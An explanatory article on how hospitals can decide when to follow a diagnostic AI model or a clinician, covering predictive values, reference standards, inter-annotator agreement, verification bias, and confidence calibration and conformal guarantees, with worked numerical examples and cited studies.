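# Deciding when to trust a model or a clinician in clinical decision support

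## The decision to be made and the ways of sharing it

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient before a decision about that patient is made. It includes risk scores in emergency departments, image-reading software in radiology and, more recently, general-purpose language models in primary care. Many of these systems now produce the same kind of judgement as the clinician, namely whether the patient has the disease. When the two judgements differ, a person or a rule has to determine which one to follow.

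*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a routine case in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a nodule that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient probably goes on to a biopsy, and if the nodule is a cyst, the procedure and the worry were unnecessary. If the endocrinologist overrides the flag, they must document their reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the override delays the patient's cancer care, and the clinician may be liable. An override takes work even when it is correct, while a needless biopsy places little burden on the endocrinologist, so a clinician short of time has a motive to accept the flag whether or not it is right.

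### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose such a tool is used for 1,000 patients with a thyroid nodule, and biopsy or later follow-up establishes each patient's diagnosis. The numbers here are invented.

| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Model clears | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here cancer (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of patients with cancer whom the model correctly flags (90 of 100, or 90%), and specificity is the share of patients without cancer whom it correctly clears (720 of 900, or 80%). Both are calculated from patients' true condition, which the endocrinologist does not yet know. When the model flags a patient, the useful figure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have cancer (90 of 270, or 33%),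 which means that two of every three flags are false. When the model clears a patient, the useful figure is the negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who do not have cancer (720 of 730, or nearly 99%).

Predictive values change with prevalence even when the tool stays the same. In a population where only 1% of nodules are malignant, 1,000 patients include 10 with cancer and 990 with benign nodules. The model flags 9 of the cancers and 198 of the benign nodules, so its positive predictive value drops to 9 of 207, about 4%. An endocrinologist who learned to trust the flag in a specialist clinic would be wrong to trust it as much in a general check-up.

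Most models produce a score, and the operating point is the score above which the output counts as positive. With a higher operating point, the model might flag 75 of the 100 cancers and 45 of the benign nodules. The positive predictive value would then rise to 63%, but the number of missed cancers would rise from 10 to 25. Clinicians also have operating points, though no one sets them explicitly. Some order a biopsy on slight suspicion, while others wait.

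This complicates any claim that one party is simply "more accurate". Suppose an endocrinologist sees the same 1,000 patients and flags 80 of the cancers and 90 of the benign nodules. Compared with the model in the table, the endocrinologist misses 10 more cancers but spares 90 people a needless biopsy. The model is better only if finding one more cancer is worth more than avoiding nine needless biopsies. That is a value judgment, and the answer is not obvious for slow-growing thyroid cancers.

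### Five ways to share the decision

A hospital that buys the tool has at least five arrangements open to it.

1. The model advises and the clinician decides. The endocrinologist sees the flag and may follow or ignore it.
2. A rule assigns each case to one of them. The tool might settle every nodule with a very low score and pass the others to the endocrinologist, who decides them without it. Passing a case from the model to a clinician in this way is deferral.
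3. A formula combines the two judgements. The endocrinologist puts the chance of cancer at 10%, the tool puts it at 60%, and the formula turns the pair into a single figure that determines whether a biopsy follows.
4. A third party arbitrates. When the two disagree, a second endocrinologist or a panel looks at the scan and settles the matter. Cases on which they agree go through without further review, including those on which both are wrong.
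5. The model decides alone. Its output leads directly to a biopsy or a discharge, and clinicians at most audit a sample afterwards.

Real programmes can mix these arrangements, for example by letting the model clear the lowest-scoring cases on its own and sending disagreements over the rest to an arbitrator. The arrangements also differ in what they require of the clinician. A formula works best, and an arbitrator learns most, when the clinician has judged the case without seeing the model's judgement. Once the clinician has seen the model's advice, their independent judgement can't be recovered unless someone recorded it beforehand.

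Official guidance tends to favour giving clinicians the final decision. Toro-Tobon notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, but objects that this rests on a fragile assumption that people already at the limit of their time and attention can catch the errors of a system whose workings they cannot inspect. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output against contrary evidence or to miss what it did not flag, makes this assumption even more fragile.

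### How accurate each side is alone

The choice among these arrangements would be easier if clinicians were far more accurate than models, or the reverse. Two 2026 studies in *Science* compared clinicians and models directly.

Microsoft tested MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), in which a single language model plays five physicians discussing a case. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another picks tests, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check for consistency. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians, and in 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians.

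All of these cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. It used 304 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series known for diagnostic puzzles. The physician or the AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases only what the participant asks for. If someone orders a test that the original patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the line of inquiry was wrong. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found eight that were possibly inappropriate and none that gave the diagnosis away. A third model graded the final answers. Its grades agreed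 well with those of physicians, and where they differed, the physicians mostly thought the model had graded too strictly, so the scoring is unlikely to explain a gap of 47 points.

The physicians' working conditions explain more of the gap. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians who could use textbooks and online references scored 36% on the hard cases, while those who could not scored 22%. The participants came mostly from general practice and general internal medicine and worked alone, according to the Chinese outlet 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026). In a hospital, such patients would normally go to specialists or a multidisciplinary team, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that the comparison included no such specialists. That objection has less force for the emergency cases, which Microsoft drew from the records of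 325 patients and which are closer to a generalist's daily work. The gap on those cases is still 33 points, and it is more informative than the gap on the hard cases for a hospital deciding whom to trust.

Most of the accuracy comes from the underlying model. According to 字母榜, GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the hard cases, and the five-role discussion raised that to 83.2%. The discussion had a larger effect on the estimated cost, which fell from $8,409 to $5,430 per case. Physicians with references spent $4,725, and a version of MAI-DxO with a budget limit spent $2,241 at 80.9% accuracy. The hard cases can't be used to measure specificity, because every one ends in a diagnosis that merited publication and so none involves a healthy patient who could be wrongly diagnosed.

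The other study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), tested OpenAI's o1 on real hospital records. OpenAI had released o1 in December 2024, and newer models had overtaken it by the time the paper came out. The model and two doctors received the emergency-room records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, as they stood at three stages of care, according to Smithsonian magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*. At triage, when a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases. The two doctors did so in 55.3% and 50.0% of cases, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

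The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), has 79 patients and slightly different figures, and it describes the procedure in detail. Both physicians were board-certified internists who had the same text as the model and nothing else. Like the model, each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them, and when asked to guess, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. In this version, o1 was right for 65.8% of patients at triage, 69.6% after the emergency physician's assessment and 79.7% on admission. The better of the two internists was right for 54.4%, 60.8% and 75.9%. The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information, and shrank from nine patients then to three on admission.

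The study compares how the model and the two internists read a chart. Neither internist could look at the patient, listen to a chest or ask a question, as a clinician at the bedside can. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the press release referred to emergency room decisions, whereas the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues concede in the preprint that emergency physicians are often less concerned with the exact diagnosis than with how urgent the case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

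A treatment decision may also have no single right answer. The physician Parsons, in *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, imagines two men of 68 with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to leave a tumour untreated, so he chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner, and is better off with monitoring. A model could diagnose both men perfectly and still lack the information about their health and preferences that distinguishes their cases. The accuracy figures above are therefore much less useful for deciding who should choose the treatment than for deciding who should make the diagnosis.

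### When the better performer is wrong

Even for diagnosis, a model that is more accurate than the clinician on average is not necessarily the better judge of each patient. Suppose the model is right on eight of ten yes-or-no cases and the clinician on seven.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 8 |
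| Clinician | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | 7 |

The model and the clinician disagree on cases 2, 4 and 6. A hospital that always follows the model gets eight cases right, while one that follows the model on cases 2 and 6 and the clinician on case 4 gets nine. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gets 7.5 right on average, which is worse than always following the model, so a hospital gains from switching between the two only if it has a sign, available before the truth is known, that identifies case 4. The model's stated confidence might be such a sign if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. No rule that only picks between the two answers can get case 9 right, since both are wrong.

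Complementarity means that the model and clinician together do better than either does alone. In the example, they must get at least nine right, because the model alone gets eight. Eight would improve on the clinician alone but not on the model.

A rule for choosing between the model and the clinician can improve on the model's score by at most the share of cases that only the clinician gets right. That share depends on how much their errors overlap, which their average accuracies barely constrain. On the hard cases, MAI-DxO scored 83% and the physicians scored 36%. If the physicians also failed on the 17% that MAI-DxO missed, choosing between them could add nothing; if they solved all of those cases, a perfect rule would reach 100%. Both are possible with these scores. A clinician who is much less accurate on average can therefore still be worth consulting, if they solve cases that the model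 gets wrong.

Giving clinicians access to a model does not guarantee the gain. For comparison with o1, Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 50 generalist physicians worked through written diagnostic cases, half with access to GPT-4. On a 100-point scale for diagnostic reasoning, physicians scored a median of 74 without GPT-4 and 76 with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92. In a similar experiment on treatment decisions, GPT-4 helped more. Physicians scored 34 without it and 41 with it, and GPT-4 alone scored 42.

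## How to establish who was right

In the ten-case example above, the hospital gained from consulting the clinician only if it could tell that the clinician was right about case 4. Anyone writing a rule for when to trust each party needs to know who was right in many past cases, both to find the signs the rule will use and to test it on fresh cases. For example, CoDoC, which learns when to leave a case to the clinician, needs the true diagnosis of every patient in its tuning data. Researchers call the evidence they take as the truth about a case the reference standard, and any error in it passes into the rule.

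### From biopsy to a single opinion

Reference standards differ in how far they depend on the same sort of judgement that they are supposed to check. Roughly from strongest to weakest, they are:

1. A biopsy or laboratory test, which examines the disease itself.
2. Long follow-up. Researchers wait to see whether the disease appears. If they stop too early they miss slow cancers, and if they wait very long they count new cancers that were not there at the time of the scan.
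3. An adjudicating panel, whose members judge the case separately and then discuss their disagreements.
4. A majority vote among clinicians who never discuss the case.
5. A single annotator, meaning one clinician whose reading becomes the label.

Weaker reference standards are common. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets used to test eye-imaging software. One grader labelled the images in 29 of them, two graders in 43, and three or more in 41. The other 54 had no stated number of graders.

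Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, measured what discussion adds to a vote. Three radiologists judged each of 1,100 chest X-rays, and three from a separate group judged the same images. Each trio then discussed its disagreements anonymously online. No definitive test was available for these patients, so the team measured how well the two trios agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means no reliability and 1 means perfect agreement.

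| Finding | Two single radiologists | Majority votes | Positive if any of three flags it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Discussion helped most with fluid in the lungs and with fractures. Radiologists who had overlooked a subtle fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so majority votes had been overruling the one person who saw it. For nodules, discussion did no better than a vote. In one patient with a possible collapsed lung, the two panels of three radiologists reached opposite answers after discussion. These results measure agreement between panels, not accuracy, since two panels can agree on a wrong answer.

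### How often clinicians agree

Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is when a disease is rare. Suppose two clinicians each flag 10% of patients at random. They will both flag 1% and both clear 81%, and so agree on 82% of patients without any skill at all. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two clinicians agree on 90% of patients and would agree on 82% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each instead flagged half of the patients, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this to more than two annotators.

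Experienced clinicians often agree poorly with one another. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, five emergency specialists read the same heart tracings for signs of a blocked coronary artery and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.399, while five residents reached 0.086. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites values of 0.34 for pathologists classifying proliferative breast lesions and 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression. The breast figure suggests that even biopsy, at the top of the ranking, may be unreliable, because a pathologist has to read it to make the diagnosis.

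Sylolypavan and colleagues also studied how disagreement between clinicians affects models trained on their judgments. Eleven intensive care consultants in Glasgow each rated how ill the patient was in the same 60 records, on a five-point scale, and the team trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings. On new patients, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. Some of that disagreement must come from training on only 60 records, but a hospital that had asked a different consultant for labels would have ended up with a noticeably different model. When the team tested the models against patient outcomes (discharge or death), a majority vote of all eleven usually did worse than a vote that left out the consultants whose ratings a model could not learn to reproduce.

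Studies should report raw agreement alongside kappa, because a low kappa does not always mean that clinicians disagree. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants rated whether a model's answer would have influenced their decision. Their ratings matched in 91.7% of cases, yet kappa was −0.028. Nearly all the ratings were the same, so the agreement expected by chance was slightly higher than 91.7%.

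### Grading a model on its teachers' labels

Suppose a radiologist labels 100 scans and gets 10 wrong, while a model gets all 100 right. If the radiologist's labels are used as the answer key, the model scores 90% and the radiologist scores 100% by definition. The model can't score higher than the radiologist on this test, because every disagreement counts as the model's error.

A model trained on a radiologist's labels may be more accurate than the radiologist, even though testing it against those labels can't show this. If the radiologist's mistakes are random, they tend to cancel out over thousands of training cases, and the model can learn the underlying pattern. If the radiologist has a fixed habit, such as grading tumours too severely, the model will learn that too. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* warns of this second outcome when one pathologist's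 annotations are used for both training and evaluation. Labels from a panel can show that a model beats an individual clinician, provided that clinician's own vote is left out of the label, but they can't show that it beats the panel.

Walter and Irwig point out that treating a senior clinician as infallible biases the measured error rates of the people compared with that clinician. The standard used to judge a model can also favour the model. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects to a study of software for animal X-rays in which the software's own output counted towards the consensus used to grade it.

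### Estimating error rates without the truth

When no biopsy exists, the pattern of disagreement between annotators still gives some information about who is reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to extract it. The data came from anaesthetists who had rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, with no record of the right answers. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the method works as follows.

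1. Guess each patient's true condition, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as the truth. Count the share of patients with the disease, and count how often each annotator was right about diseased and about healthy patients. This gives the prevalence and each annotator's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each patient has the disease.
4. Go back to step 2 with the probabilities in place of the guesses, so that a patient with a 30% probability counts as 0.3 of a diseased patient and 0.7 of a healthy one. Repeat until the figures stop changing.

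Step 3 is where the method departs from a vote. Say that prevalence is 10%. Annotator A has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and annotator B has 0.90 and 0.95. A says that a patient is diseased and B says healthy. A vote would tie. The method multiplies the probabilities for each possible truth:

- Diseased: 0.10 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.0080
- Healthy: 0.90 × (1 − 0.90) × 0.95 = 0.0855

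The probability of disease is 0.0080 / (0.0080 + 0.0855), or about 8.6%. Among 10,000 such patients, this pair of answers would come up for 80 with the disease and 855 without it. If the two annotators swapped answers, with B saying diseased and A saying healthy, the probability would be about 31%. A vote would be tied in both cases, even though disease is much more likely when the better annotator is the one who flags it.

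That example took the error rates as given, but estimating them without known answers requires more than two annotators. Two annotators can produce four combinations of answers, and since the shares of the four must add up to 1, only three of those shares are independent. There are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Three annotators give seven independent shares for seven unknowns. A hospital with one model and one clinician therefore needs a third opinion or some cases with known answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which applies the method to two language models sorting comments in computer code, starts from 400 human labels.

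Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied the method to five dentists who had looked for decay on X-rays of the same teeth. On 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist saw decay. The estimates showed that this dentist was much better at recognising decayed teeth than healthy ones, while the reverse was true of the other four. A report of decay from the fifth dentist alone is therefore weak evidence, but a rating of "healthy" from that dentist is strong evidence that the tooth is sound. Pullin and colleagues also reanalysed the anaesthetists' ratings and found almost no doubt about the correct rating for 40 of the 45 patients. They caution that the original procedure tends to be overconfident, sometimes estimating that an annotator never makes a particular kind of mistake, and recommend a Bayesian version that keeps track of the uncertainty.

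The annotator can also be a machine. *BayesPath* (2026) has an AI system label several views of each tissue slide and uses an adapted form of the method to estimate which tissues the system tends to confuse. It identified the main errors, such as mistaking heart tissue for muscle, without any true labels.

### When annotators share an error

Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is valid only if the annotators err independently among patients with the same true condition. If they do, then at the rates above, A and B would both flag 720 diseased patients and 45 healthy ones out of 10,000, so a patient flagged by both has a 94% probability of disease. But if the same harmless shadow misleads both annotators, so that A also wrongly flags every healthy patient whom B wrongly flags, they both flag 450 healthy patients instead of 45. The true probability of disease is then 62%, even though neither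 annotator's sensitivity or specificity has changed.

Shared mistakes can distort estimates of annotators' accuracy. If two of three annotators trained in the same department and learned the same mistake, their agreement raises their estimated accuracy and lowers that of the third annotator, who was right. A model trained on one annotator's labels is a poor choice of third opinion because it can learn that annotator's mistakes.

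Models and clinicians sometimes fail on the same patients. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent with three intensive care clinicians in predicting whether patients would die within 90 days. The researchers deliberately included many of the agent's errors in the set of 72 patients, and it was wrong about 33 of them. In 20 of those 33, at least two of the three clinicians were also wrong, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed the agent's mistake. Many of these patients probably had surprising outcomes. The researchers could count the shared errors only because the records showed who had died.

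### Patients whom nobody flags

Biopsies avoid some of these problems, but doctors do not biopsy everyone. Verification bias arises when a patient's chance of getting the decisive test depends on the judgement researchers want to assess. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found |
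|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50 of 55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35 of 60, or 58%. If patients without a biopsy resemble those with the same scan result who had one, the abnormal-scan group would contain about 67 cancers and the normal-scan group 50. Sensitivity would then drop to 57%, and specificity would rise to 91%. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the five cancers found by biopsy after a normal scan. It would be 69% with three such cancers and 49% with seven.

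Studies that compare a model with a clinician usually test every patient whom either of them flags. Suppose there are 100 cancers, of which the model finds 80, the clinician finds 70, and both miss 12. The tests confirm only 88 cancers, so the study reports sensitivities of 91% and 80% instead of 80% and 70%. The ratio between the two is still correct, so the study can show which of them finds more cancers. It can't show how many cancers a hospital would miss by relying on both, which the hospital needs to know if it plans to discharge patients whom neither flags. Old records put the model at a disadvantage because only the clinician's flags led to biopsies. A cancer that only the model flagged counts as a false alarm unless it surfaced later.

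Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, report a sensitivity of 100% for stomach cancer and related malignancies in 848 cases from the National Health Service (NHS) in Wales. Pathologists first diagnosed each case without AI. If the AI system agreed, the pathologist's diagnosis became the reference standard. If it disagreed, at least two experts reviewed the case, knowing what the system had found. The review found a cancer that a pathologist had diagnosed as a benign ulcer, and special staining confirmed it. That finding is well supported, but the 100% is less certain, because a cancer missed by both the pathologist and the system would count as a correct clearance. With two such cancers, the true sensitivity would be 40 of 42, or 95%, but the published figure would still be 100%. The system's maker employs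 several of the study's authors.

The main way to establish who was right is to follow patients up. Without follow-up, a study can count the cancers an arrangement finds but not those it misses. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies by the number of cancers found per 1,000 screens, which leaves out any cancer nobody flagged. By comparison, an evaluation in NHS breast screening followed women for 39 months.

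### Doubtful reference labels

Sometimes the label used to grade a diagnosis is defensible but answers a different question from the one the model answered. Bao and colleagues graded their agent's diagnoses against the main diagnosis in the hospital record. One patient had a scan the day after surgeons removed an inflamed gallbladder. The agent diagnosed the abdominal bleeding described in the scan report, but the record listed the gallbladder inflammation that had led to the operation. The agent's answer was therefore counted as a confident error.

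Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, encountered doubtful labels when they tested a language model and a clinician, a certified emergency medical technician, on transcripts of 60 simulated emergency calls. Both followed each conversation and named a diagnosis when they had enough evidence. By the end of the conversations, the clinician's diagnosis matched the reference label in 54 cases (90%) and the model's in 48 (80%). Ge and colleagues suggest that the clinician's other six diagnoses may have differed from the labels because the crews did not say aloud everything they observed, or because the scenarios lacked details. If the crews left things unsaid, a label could be right about the patient even though nobody could have reached it from the transcript.

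If the clinician was right in all six cases, the clinician's score rises to 100% and the model's falls between 70% and 90%, depending on its answers in those cases, so the clinician is still ahead. The model's lead after 30% of the dialogue is less secure. It matched 42 labels to the clinician's 37, and six wrong labels could reverse that. A panel review of only those six cases would not settle who was right, because the clinician may also have agreed with wrong labels. The panel would have to judge all 60 calls without seeing the labels or either party's answers.

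## What a model's confidence score tells you

In the ten-case example, the hospital needed a way to tell, before the true diagnosis was known, that the model was wrong about case 4. The easiest candidate to obtain is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. With enough past cases whose true diagnoses are known, researchers can check whether the model is wrong more often when its confidence is low.

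A model's confidence in its answer is different from the probability of disease. If a model gives a 5% chance of cancer, its confidence in the answer "no cancer" is 95%. Very low and very high risk scores therefore both indicate high confidence, while scores near 50% indicate low confidence.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 90% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. It ranks well if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

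| Confidence | Patients | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 55% |
| All | 100 | 77 | 23 | 77% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers, weighted by the number of patients at each level:

ECE = 0.40 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.40 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.20 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.106

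The model is overconfident at every level, by about 11 percentage points on average. Real scores take many values, so researchers first sort them into bins, and the result depends somewhat on the bins they choose.

The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For confidence, this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table contains 77 × 23 = 1,771 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 954 pairs and the same confidence in 543, so the AUROC is (954 + 271.5) / 1,771, or 0.69. The AUROC would be 0.5 for an uninformative score and 1 for a perfect one.

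A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among the answers a hospital accepts against coverage, the share of cases in which it accepts the model's answer. If the hospital accepts only answers with a confidence score of 0.99, coverage is 40% and 4 of the 40 accepted answers are wrong, an error rate of 10%. Accepting the answers at 0.90 as well raises coverage to 80% and the error rate to 17.5%, and accepting every answer raises the error rate to 23%. No threshold in this example brings the error rate below 10%. The curve is most useful to a hospital that wants the model to settle some cases alone, because it shows what share of cases the model can take over at a given error rate.

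Good calibration does not guarantee good ranking. A model that was right about 77 of 100 patients and reported a confidence of 0.77 for all of them would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this when comparing ways to get MedGemma, Google's medical model, to state its confidence about medical images. The prompting method SteerConf had an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. Their own training method had a worse ECE, 0.184, but a better AUROC, 0.926. SteerConf's scores clustered around the model's average accuracy, which keeps calibration error low but makes it hard to tell right answers from wrong ones. On the hardest of their three benchmarks, where the models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, no method ranked answers better than chance.

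### Correcting overconfidence

Temperature scaling is a simple fix for poor calibration. It divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Researchers choose the temperature that best fits cases with known answers. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature of 2 replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 0.75. Applying this temperature to the table above changes 0.99 to 0.91 and 0.60 to 0.55, and lowers the ECE from 0.106 to less than 0.01.

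However, the order of the patients stays the same, so the AUROC is still 0.69 and no threshold brings the error rate below 10%. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, found this pattern in vision-language models, which take both images and text. They used Platt scaling, a related method that fits a logistic curve. On open-ended questions about medical images, it cut the ECE of the models' stated confidence from 0.419 to 0.042 on average and left the AUROC unchanged. To improve the ranking, they had to add new information. They used an estimate of whether each answer was grounded in the image, which raised the AUROC by about 5 points on average.

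### Guarantees and their limits

Conformal prediction gives a list of diagnoses instead of a single answer, and the list contains the true diagnosis in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

1. Collect 99 past patients with known diagnoses, and note the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis.
2. Sort these probabilities and take the tenth lowest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.15.
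3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability the model assigns to their true diagnosis is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100. The list misses the true diagnosis only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. This holds even for a badly calibrated model, although a poor model produces long lists.

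The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have a rare cancer, the lists could omit it every time and still contain the true diagnosis for 90% of patients. Lists with a single diagnosis may also be right less than 90% of the time, and those are the ones a hospital would most like to act on without review.

A related method, Learn-then-Test, limits the error rate among accepted answers. It accounts for the possibility that the observed error rate is lower than the true rate by luck. Suppose a threshold accepts 50 answers whose correctness is known, and 5 are wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but a true rate of 20% would produce five or fewer mistakes about one time in twenty. The hospital can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 20%. To claim a rate below 5%, it would need at least 59 accepted answers with no mistakes, and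 more if it tried several thresholds.

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, applied this method to five vision-language models that answered questions about medical images. When they chose thresholds for single models by observed error alone, the error on new questions exceeded a 20% limit in 409 of 778 tests. When they chose thresholds with the statistical margin, the error exceeded the limit in 1 of 210 tests. The margin reduces coverage, and at a limit of 5% they could not certify any answers.

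Any errors in the labels weaken such a certificate, and in this study the labels came from another language model that compared each answer with the benchmark's key. The certificate also applies only to questions like those in the labelled sample. In the main analysis, different questions about the same image could appear in both the labelled sample and the test. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues required the guarantee to hold for new images, scores that had not been adapted to medical data yielded no certificate on SLAKE, a set of questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans.

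### Where the confidence comes from

Language and vision-language models offer at least four sources of confidence.

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. These probabilities can be averaged over the answer.
- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model for a number. This is the only source that a clinician sees in an ordinary chat window.
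- **Agreement across repeated answers.** The user asks the same question many times and counts how often the most common answer comes up. Twenty answers cost about twenty times as much as one.
- **Trained probes.** A small separate model reads the internal activity of the main model and predicts whether its answer is right. This requires access to the model's internals and training examples with known answers.

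Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared nine methods. The table shows results for five of them on SLAKE, pooled over the five models. The last column is the share of answers a hospital could accept with a certified error rate of at most 20%.

| Method | AUROC | ECE | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (mean entropy) | 0.658 | not applicable | 11.5% |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 0.301 | 0% |
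| Confidence averaged over ten paraphrases and the original question | 0.634 | 0.150 | 3.6% |
| Trained probe (InternalInspector) | 0.681 | 0.031 | 7.6% |
| Trained probe (BICR) | 0.695 | 0.203 | 6.0% |

InternalInspector has the best calibration (ECE) and BICR the best ranking (AUROC), but more answers can be certified with plain token probabilities than with either method. Both metrics average over the whole confidence scale, whereas a hospital that accepts only the most confident answers needs few mistakes among those answers.

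The certified shares are low partly because a single threshold was applied to five models of very different accuracy. With a separate threshold for each of the three most accurate models, the best method certified about half of each model's answers. Another reason is that the probes in the table were trained on everyday photographs. Using 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions, half to retrain BICR and half to set the threshold, raised the certified share over all five models from 6.8% to 37.6%.

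A probe can do well without measuring how the model processed the scan. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the text of the questions, and it ranked the SLAKE answers better than the original BICR probe did (AUROC 0.786 against 0.695). Much of the ranking therefore reflects which kinds of question the models tend to answer correctly. On another benchmark, the researchers replaced the medical images with unrelated photographs. Some answers stayed the same, which suggests that the model had not relied on the scan, but none of the trained probes gave those answers lower confidence.

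Token probabilities also did better than stated confidence on text. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2,487 US medical exam questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Token probabilities scored lower for every model, although for GPT-4o, one of the strongest tested, the scores were close, at 0.09 and 0.10.

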